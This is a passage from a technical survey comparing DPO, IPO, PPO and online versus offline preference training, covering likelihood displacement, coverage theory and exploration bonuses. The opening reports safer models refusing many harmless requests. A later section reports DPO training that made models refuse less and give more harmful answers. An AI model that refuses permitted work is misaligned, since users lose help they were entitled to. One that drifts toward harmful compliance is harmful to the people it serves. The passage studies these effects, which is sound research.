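The choice between IPO and DPO made little difference to safety here, unlike in the summarisation test. Sampling from the moving average and showing the judge both responses at once mattered much more. The pairwise judge's advantage does not imply that its preferences were cyclic, because comparing two responses directly can also be easier than scoring them consistently. The safer models sometimes complied with far fewer harmless requests. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the DPO version, its compliance with such requests on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

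## Experiments that separate the loss from the sampling

In the safety experiments by Paulus and colleagues, the source of the responses mattered far more than the choice between the IPO and DPO losses. Most comparisons can't separate these effects because they change the loss, the responses and the labeller together. In May 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of sampling by training models with the IPO loss both offline and online. They then tested five possible reasons for the difference between the offline and online results.

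### One loss, offline and online

Online learning has an obvious advantage when it brings in new information, as when a robot tries an action and observes the result. The advantage is less obvious in RLHF because the labeller is usually a model fitted to the same comparisons that offline training uses, so labelling new responses adds no new human judgements.

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, treated its judgements as the true preferences, and used it to relabel every pair. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, they first trained a 770-million-parameter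 preference model on those pairs, then used it to label the policy's new responses at every step.

The large model also judged the results, comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent that had been trained online with the large model as its labeller. Every run started from the same SFT model, which had been trained to imitate both responses in every pair. The offline data were therefore closer to the policy's own outputs than in many real projects, which should have helped offline training.

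The paper prints the IPO loss with a target gap of $\beta/2$, but describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation. These are inconsistent, because a larger target lets the policy move further. In the paper's appendix, the loss on a pair with log-ratio gap $h$ is

$$\left(\beta h - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \beta^2\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

so the target should be $1/(2\beta)$, as in the original derivation of IPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the online runs, that is 5 rather than 0.05.

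Different settings move a policy away from the SFT model at different speeds, so the researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence from that model instead of against training steps. On all four datasets, the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual sign of over-optimisation. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their advantage at the peak was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chat. The paper shows these gaps only as curves, so their size is less certain than their direction.

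Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation. The offline curves pool runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting taken from earlier tuning on the summaries. However, the plots are not adjusted for computation, and online training requires more of it.

### Testing five explanations

Online training may do better because its data are more varied, since the responses come from many successive versions of the policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, the pairs should reproduce the online run, because both policies start with the same weights and make the same updates, and the two runs did match almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, most of the online run's advantage disappeared,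 even though the data were the same.

The chat dataset was a partial exception, since offline training on its shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. On the other datasets, variety alone could not explain the gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell once the order became sufficiently random. The likely reason is that shuffling gives an early policy responses that only a later one would write. (Variety here means the range of responses in the data, not the formal bound on probability ratios that theories of online training call coverage.)

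To test whether offline training does worse because weak models wrote its data, the researchers took the final policy from an online run, generated two new responses to each prompt and had the large model, the most accurate judge, label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, even though the responses were much better than the originals.

Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of the theory, in which IPO's optimum improves on the policy $\mu$ that wrote the data. They suspect the assumption that $\mu$ gives every response some probability. But the theory itself promises less than this. The optimum $\pi^*$ maximises the win rate against $\mu$ minus the KL penalty. Since it must do at least as well on that objective as $\mu$ does,

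$$P(\pi^* \succ \mu) \ge \tfrac12 - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

If $\mu$ has moved much further from the SFT model than the optimum $\pi^*$ has, $\pi^*$ can lose to $\mu$. This still doesn't explain why the trained policy barely improved on the SFT model, so the missing responses probably matter too.

Offline training teaches a policy to classify responses as preferred or rejected by giving the preferred response a higher log-ratio. Separate preference models of the same size classified responses better, with training accuracy of about 70–90%, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. More accurate labels from these models could have given online training its advantage.

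Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies classified slightly less than half of the original pairs correctly, yet wrote better responses than the offline ones. An online policy's training data change as it learns, so it never has to become good at classifying a fixed set of pairs. None of the policies classified its own samples significantly better than chance, which suggests that all of them were far from the theoretical optimum.

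Chen and colleagues' study of preference rankings found a similar weakness in many published models. Most models trained with RLHF or DPO gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. The DPO version of Zephyr did so for 42% of pairs in AlpacaFarm's validation data, although perfect optimisation would reach about 99% at a typical $\beta$. Length explains part of this gap, because preferred responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Adjusting for length raised the figure to 54%.

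IPO and DPO use contrastive losses, which raise one response's probability relative to another's. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only imitates the better of two responses. Online training still did better on most of the datasets, but offline training was as good or slightly better on the chat data. With this loss, shuffled online data gave about the same results as online training, so variety in the data seems to explain much more of the gap than it does with a contrastive loss, which also depends on when the model sees each pair.

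Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, reached higher peaks, and the gap between offline and online training narrowed slowly as models grew. On two of the three tasks in this test, scaling did more to close the gap between shuffled online data and online training. These results are hard to interpret because the larger models also trained with smaller batches, for fewer steps, and after shorter supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The 770-million-parameter model had seen its SFT data three or four times, while the 11-billion-parameter model had seen only about half of it.

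### Data close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues also varied which models generated the offline responses. They paired responses from the SFT model with responses from an online policy at step 800, and paired the step-800 responses with responses from the policy at step 4,000. The large model labelled all the pairs. Offline training did better when one of the responses came from the SFT model. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

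The original dataset was also hard to improve on. The SFT model had been trained on both responses in every pair, so each pair was roughly equivalent to two samples from that model. Such data resemble those collected in the first steps of an online run, when the policy has hardly changed. They become less suitable as training goes on, but they are still a better starting point than responses the policy would almost never generate.

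Given this finding, developers can improve offline training by generating the preference pairs with the model they are about to train. How closely this can match online training depends on how often they refresh the pairs.

### How preferred responses lose probability

In these experiments, the preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely in every run. An online policy can make them less likely because it has found better responses outside the dataset. But their probability fell most steeply offline, where the policy learns only from the dataset's responses.

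As in the earlier two-response example, both responses in a pair can become less likely while the loss falls. It is less clear why training would lower both probabilities when it could raise that of the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the effect to how a language model represents its outputs.

A model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying the token's vector by a hidden vector that represents the text so far. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer is "No", with vector (2, 0), the rejected answer is "Never", with vector (3, 1), and the only other possible answer is "Yes", with vector (−2, 0).

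To increase the gap between "No" and "Never", gradient descent moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors, (−1, −1). If only the hidden vector changes and the step size is 0.5, the result is:

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Change in score | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Probability after | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

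The step raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 2 to 5.4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.644. But "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely, and "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

Razin and colleagues call the loss of probability on preferred responses *likelihood displacement*, and they produced it by training models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect is sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability. The results were similar with the IPO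 loss and without prior fine-tuning.

For longer responses, they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces while reading the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the preferred one should lose more probability. The researchers trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a different level of similarity. The groups ranked in exactly the same order by score and by severity of displacement. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

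*DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds that DPO makes both preferred and rejected responses in held-out data much less likely, and links this to how similar the responses in modern preference pairs are.

### When the model's own samples make it less safe

In the most worrying example in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from each model to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own answers, solely to make it refuse.

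DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the prompts before training, so more than 70% of the preference pairs contained two refusals. As DPO reduced the probability of the worse refusal, the probability of the better one also fell, and some of the lost probability shifted to harmful answers.

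Sampling from the policy before training was not enough to prevent refusals from dropping. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from other models did not reduce refusals, even though those answers were off-policy. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response did too, but it increased refusals less than the filtering did.

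These runs sampled all their pairs before training began. An online run would probably have started to generate the harmful answers as they became more likely, and a judge could then have rejected them. Fresh sampling does not change how the loss treats two similar refusals, but it means that later updates can correct the resulting shift towards harmful answers.

### DPO against PPO

DPO can make unlabelled responses more likely. In principle, PPO's KL penalty on its own samples should protect it from this. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO in this way.

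In one published example, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only recorded comparison favours the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, even if the first has a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty on the third response would be infinite. A real model, however, never gives a response exactly zero probability. If the third response started at one in a million, the penalty for this policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only about 1.2 units of reward, and a large enough error in the reward model could outweigh it.

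The researchers then compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming tasks. The dialogue and safety models have 7 billion parameters, and the programming models have 34 billion:

| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
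| APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

On dialogue, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap in reward between DPO and PPO. The difference between iterative DPO and PPO was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses. It preferred PPO in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO in 28%, with the rest tied. On safety, iteration made the model as safe as PPO did but didn't make it more helpful.

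The mismatch between the policy and the data had a large effect in the safety experiments. When DPO started from an SFT model trained on unrelated instructions, the resulting model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The last step also made the model much less helpful, because those pairs contained most of the information about helpfulness.

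The programming results are harder to attribute to stale data, because iterative DPO made the SFT model worse even with fresh samples and almost perfect labels from test cases. Pang and colleagues' mathematics models improved over four rounds, but their training added an NLL term on the correct solutions, which the programming runs apparently lacked. When the model found no correct program, Xu and colleagues also used one from the dataset as the preferred response, so some pairs were not fully on-policy. Displacement may therefore explain some of the failure, though they did not test this.

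PPO needed careful tuning to perform well. With a batch size of 64, the basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better a sampled response did than expected) raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Tuning therefore changed PPO's score by much more than the gap between tuned PPO and iterative DPO. According to the paper's abstract, PPO surpasses other methods in all cases, but with a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, SFT scored slightly higher than PPO, at 30.0% against 29.4%.

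*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison and found a smaller gap between the two methods. The researchers trained TÜLU 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average over 11 benchmarks, a statistically significant difference. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5).

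The choice of dataset made a much larger difference. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Better reward models improved PPO surprisingly little. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was much better than a 13-billion-parameter one at choosing the best of 16 responses, but using it in PPO raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%.

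A gap between DPO and PPO cannot be attributed to sampling alone, because PPO also has a separate reward model, a different loss and a KL penalty on its own responses. Larger effects may also cancel out in the 0.7-point average, as the results for coding and truthfulness suggest.

### When on-policy samples matter

These studies don't explain why fresh sampling helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) suggest that it depends on how often the starting policy already writes the best responses. If it writes them often, offline data will include many of them. If it rarely does, training has to move the policy a long way, and old samples soon become a poor guide.

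The experiments used artificial rewards based on length. One reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the starting policy rarely produced. Another favoured responses close to the data's average length of 203 tokens. The experiments also varied how many responses were sampled before drawing new ones from the updated policy. The size of each gradient batch stayed the same, so larger samples meant staler data.

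Fresher samples helped PPO improve faster and get better results with the short-response reward, but made almost no difference with the average-length reward. The advantage was largest when the preference data was also skewed towards lengths that the starting policy rarely produced. Fresher samples again gave higher reward when the test was repeated on AlpacaFarm with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and two other algorithms.

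In real tasks, too, the highest-reward responses may be far from what the starting policy usually produces, because people and automatic judges often prefer longer answers than the SFT model usually writes. Distance from the starting policy might also explain why the chat dataset behaved differently in the Google DeepMind study. If its preferred responses were already likely under the SFT model, imitating them could be enough, but the study did not measure this.

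Tajwar and colleagues also separated fresh sampling from what they call a negative gradient, an update that explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses. DPO, IPO and PPO all have one, while supervised training on the preferred responses doesn't. Methods with either feature generally outperformed offline imitation, and combining the two helped further. The negative gradient moves probability away from bad responses quickly, which seems to be a large part of why contrastive losses are useful. It also causes displacement when the two responses are too similar.

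### How much the choice of loss matters

Contrastive losses often differ only modestly in performance. DPO was the only one of these losses that Ivison and colleagues studied, because earlier comparisons had found that its variants performed similarly. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that IPO and DPO give similar win rates at a given KL divergence.

Some experiments did find a difference between losses. Online IPO clearly beat online DPO on Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation task, and KTO averaged higher than DPO on the Zephyr tests, though KTO's inventors ran that comparison.

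Comparing the losses at identical settings can be misleading, because IPO needs a smaller $\beta$ than DPO, and KTO needs a higher learning rate. A fair test should tune each method separately and compare the results at similar KL divergences, because comparing only the final checkpoints can favour whichever method happened to stop near its peak.

Response length can also distort the comparison. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, correcting for length removed more than half of the iterative method's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Length can affect training too. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one in the pairs most prone to displacement.

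When only the source of the responses changes, fresh samples usually matter more than the choice between DPO and IPO. The best evidence comes from the shuffled-data test, which kept the loss, responses and labels the same and changed only their order. But this result holds for contrastive losses on particular tasks, and the loss still matters. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding the NLL term to DPO in the first round improved accuracy more than the next three rounds of fresh sampling did together.

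## Theories of why fresh samples help

Fresh labels add no human judgements when they come from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons that offline DPO uses. The benefit of online training is then puzzling, because sampling and scoring more responses only processes existing data. Processing can lose information about the data's source but never create any, a basic result in information theory called the data processing inequality.

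In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) showed precisely why it is puzzling that fresh samples help. They proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, the policy class contains the optimal policy, and training finds that policy exactly. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they leave out most responses.

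They then ran an experiment as close to these conditions as they could. Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, and the policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed a pair. Both online and offline runs used the DPO loss with the same settings. Online DPO still clearly beat offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail in practice.

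### Responses that the data leave out

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through coverage, a formal limit on how much more likely a response can be under a policy than under the distribution that supplied the data. They take the reference model as that distribution. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ the model could represent,

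$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

Local coverage requires a similar bound, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

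They also prove that DPO and IPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero, and people are evenly split between A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has the same log-ratio, $\log 0.6$, for A and B. The gap between their implicit rewards is zero, which is correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, each of these rewards is wrong by only 0.05. But the policy produces C 40% of the time, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Unlike the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, which relied on a unanimous preference, this one works when preferences are divided.

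RLHF guards against this, as in the earlier example, by penalising KL divergence on the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$ (20 when $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$), so local coverage is enough.

This argument depends heavily on the limit on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave C an unlimited reward. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO has no comparable limit on its implicit reward. Assuming a limit also reconciles their result with the equivalence theorem, under which the reward model can represent anything the policy can, including extreme rewards for unseen responses.

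The bounds do not predict how badly DPO will do. A real language model gives every response some probability, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is finite but enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. A policy that always wrote that response would make $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ at least $10^{60}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, but it can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence.

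The theory does make a testable prediction, which is that sampling from the policy should help even if nobody labels the samples. Song and colleagues tested this with a method called HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). It trains on the offline pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from the policy's own unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, the results were:

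| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO did better and drifted less, but its win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up. Swamy and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that regularisation is only part of the explanation. Their online runs also outperformed their offline runs, even though both used the same form of regularisation.

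It is sometimes good for unseen responses to gain probability. In another example, Song and colleagues give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference model makes all three equally likely. If the data only compare the second response with the third, and people prefer the second, training shifts the model's weights towards the first feature. A large enough update changes the probabilities from one third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both responses in the data become less likely, but the result is good if the first response is the best. The same mechanism causes harmful displacement when the shift favours a bad response.

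### Judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximises it. For example, checking whether a summary covers the main points of a post is often easier than writing one that does.

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, but some of those functions are easier to learn than others. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model can learn a simple reward from a limited set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then turns that reward into a policy, which takes more computation but no more human data. In effect, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. The advantage comes from this built-in preference for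 simple rewards, not from new information.

DPO also learns a reward, but only as a sum of the policy's log-probabilities for each token. To choose a token well, the policy must account for how good the possible continuations are, whereas a reward model only has to score the complete response. Finding the optimal policy for a given reward is therefore a hard planning problem, even though the DPO derivation gives a formula for converting an optimal policy into a reward.

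Several of Swamy and colleagues' experiments support this account:

- The separate reward model classified held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. Removing the reference model from DPO closed only part of the gap.
- A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.
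- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate. This counts against the idea that extra samples help mainly by making the optimisation easier.

They also tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, so online training should not help. When the policy wrote two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. Another test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A model needs to know the human summary to judge by this measure, and a model that knows it could copy it. Online training again brought no improvement.

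Both results fit the theory, but other explanations would also predict them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it was not given the human summary. Bad labels would remove the benefit of online training under any theory. Swamy and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the reward or the policy directly.

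The theory also predicts that the gap between online and offline training will disappear with enough human comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy without a reward model. In the researchers' experiments, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they increased the dataset to its full size. They conclude that the full dataset is still far too small, which leaves the prediction untested.

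### Better samples from each round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes during training. The first batch of comparisons gives a rough estimate of the target policy. The updated policy then generates responses that are more informative about the target, so the next batch gives a better estimate from the same number of labels. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

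They describe each response by a vector of features and measure coverage by how much those features vary. If the target policy's responses have 100 times as much variance in some direction as the current policy's, the coverage coefficient is at least 100, and comparisons of the current policy's responses reveal little about that direction. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient for any policy whose parameters are within a distance $r$ of the target's. It is at most $e^{2r}$ and may be much smaller. If a policy at distance $r_k$ generates $n$ pairs, then with high probability the next policy is within a distance $r_{k+1}$, where

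$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{c\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $c$ collects the constants and a logarithmic factor.

As an illustration, take the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3 and batches just large enough to halve it in the first round. An offline learner that draws the same number of pairs from the starting policy improves much more slowly:

| Distance from the target | Start | 1 batch | 2 batches | 3 batches | 4 batches |
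|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 3 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Offline | 3 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

By this formula, the offline learner would need about 330 batches to get as close as the on-policy learner does with four. On-policy progress also levels off, because a fixed batch size limits precision even with ideal coverage.

The general theorem has the same pattern. If the starting distance is at most $R$, then after $K$ rounds the squared distance is at most the larger of $R^2\eta^{2K}$ and a term of order $R^2/n$. Here $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\eta$ requires larger batches. The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the methods need the following numbers of comparisons, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

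$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $R = 5$, $C(R) = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this works out to a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation because the factor multiplying $C(R)$ falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\log(R/\varepsilon)$. The on-policy total still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

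The guarantee requires every batch to exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$. It also assumes that:

- the log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, apart from normalisation, and the policy class contains the target;
- the target's responses vary in every feature direction;
- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labeller draws from the true preferences;
- each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss;
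- $\beta$ is of order $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards bounded.

Even at $\beta R = 1$, the threshold includes a factor of about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features, so developers can't use it to choose a batch size. A variant of the theorem does suggest dividing the labels so that batches are larger early on, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

This theory assumes that labels reflect people's true preferences, so every fresh label adds information. A reward model trained on the old comparisons can't add information in this way, so the theory does not solve the original puzzle. With an imperfect labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead of people's.

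Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their offline baseline trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round, while the on-policy run generated new pairs for each of five rounds. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO scored much higher, and offline DPO deteriorated after its first epoch. But the on-policy model trained on five times as many different pairs, so the experiment does not test the theorem's claim about the number of comparisons needed.

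On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 39.8 after one round of on-policy DPO, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three. Three epochs of offline DPO reached 41.3. The steady improvement fits the theory, but these scores don't measure coverage or distance from the target, so they cannot confirm the exponential rate.

### Variety, coverage and order

Tang and colleagues found that shuffling an online run's pairs removed most of its advantage, which seems to conflict with coverage theories. The shuffled dataset contained all the responses the online policy had trained on, so it should presumably cover the relevant responses just as well.

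A varied dataset can still lack good coverage in the formal sense. Song and colleagues' condition limits a probability ratio for every possible response, most of which never appear in any dataset. Adding more kinds of response to a dataset does not stop DPO from shifting probability to a kind that is still missing.

Shuffling also removes the form of KL control that Song and colleagues consider important. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss. When samples come from the current policy, the squared term in that loss has the same average gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant factor. After shuffling, most samples come from earlier or later versions of the policy, so that term's average gradient no longer matches that of a KL penalty on the current policy. The result is therefore compatible with the coverage theory but does not confirm it.

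None of the three theories directly explains why order matters. Their theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum, which for a fixed set of pairs does not depend on their order. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, each of which depends on the current policy. The idea that judging is easier than writing does not predict the effect of shuffling either, because the shuffled pairs kept their labels from the preference model.

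Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since with a reward model and unlimited computation one could find the optimal policy without sampling from it. Their objection applies to exact optimisation, while the shuffling result comes from ordinary gradient training. A full explanation would need a theory of how individual updates change the policy, which these papers do not provide.

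### Exploring beyond the current policy

On-policy sampling is also limited, because a labeller can only judge responses the policy writes. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, a set of 60,000 samples has about a 94% chance of missing it. The policy will then learn to write it more often only if training happens to generalise from other responses.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that this can make online DPO fail even with only two possible responses. For $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy in the first $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the RLHF objective. Each round adds one pair. The formula gives about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ but only six at $\beta = 0.05$, so the result matters mainly when regularisation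 is very weak and the developer wants the policy to move far from the reference model. It is consistent with Kim and colleagues' theorem, which requires a first batch large enough to make up for poor initial coverage.

The paper's remedy, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response, $y$, and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde{y}$. After a labeller compares them, the policy minimises

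$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_i, \tilde{y}_i) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i|x_i),$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a labelled pair and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second sum lowers the probability of the reference model's usual responses, so other responses must become more likely.

This is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning in which an agent acts on the most favourable view that fits its data. In the DPO derivation, a response's reward equals its implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. This second term is the best achievable value of the RLHF objective for that prompt. If a response's reward is known, a lower implicit reward therefore implies a higher best value, which amounts to assuming that better responses exist elsewhere. If they do exist, the policy improves; otherwise, it tries some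 bad responses, and training on their labels corrects it.

The theoretical guarantee is that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the best policy from $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{T}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The coverability constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures coverage under the best possible data distribution rather than under the reference model's. If there are only two possible responses, it is at most 2, because sampling both equally gives each a probability of 1/2, no matter how rarely the reference model generates one of them.

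The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, and exact minimisation of the XPO loss in every round. The last assumption is especially demanding because the bonus makes the problem non-convex even for simple policies. According to the paper, the problem is likely to become harder to solve as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

Researchers proposed two similar bonuses for DPO at about the same time, in value-incentivised preference optimisation and self-exploring language models. According to *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, the first has a guarantee only for linear models, and that guarantee worsens exponentially as regularisation weakens, while the second has no guarantee on the number of samples needed.

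Kim and colleagues also suggest drawing half the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover every feature direction. For their linear policies, this needs only two rounds, and the batch size does not depend on the initial coverage. But finding the fixed distribution requires a calculation for each prompt over all possible responses, which is impractical for a language model.

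The XPO experiment used the prompts and starting model from *RLHF Workflow*, with three rounds and two responses per prompt. The table compares XPO with iterative DPO under the same conditions:

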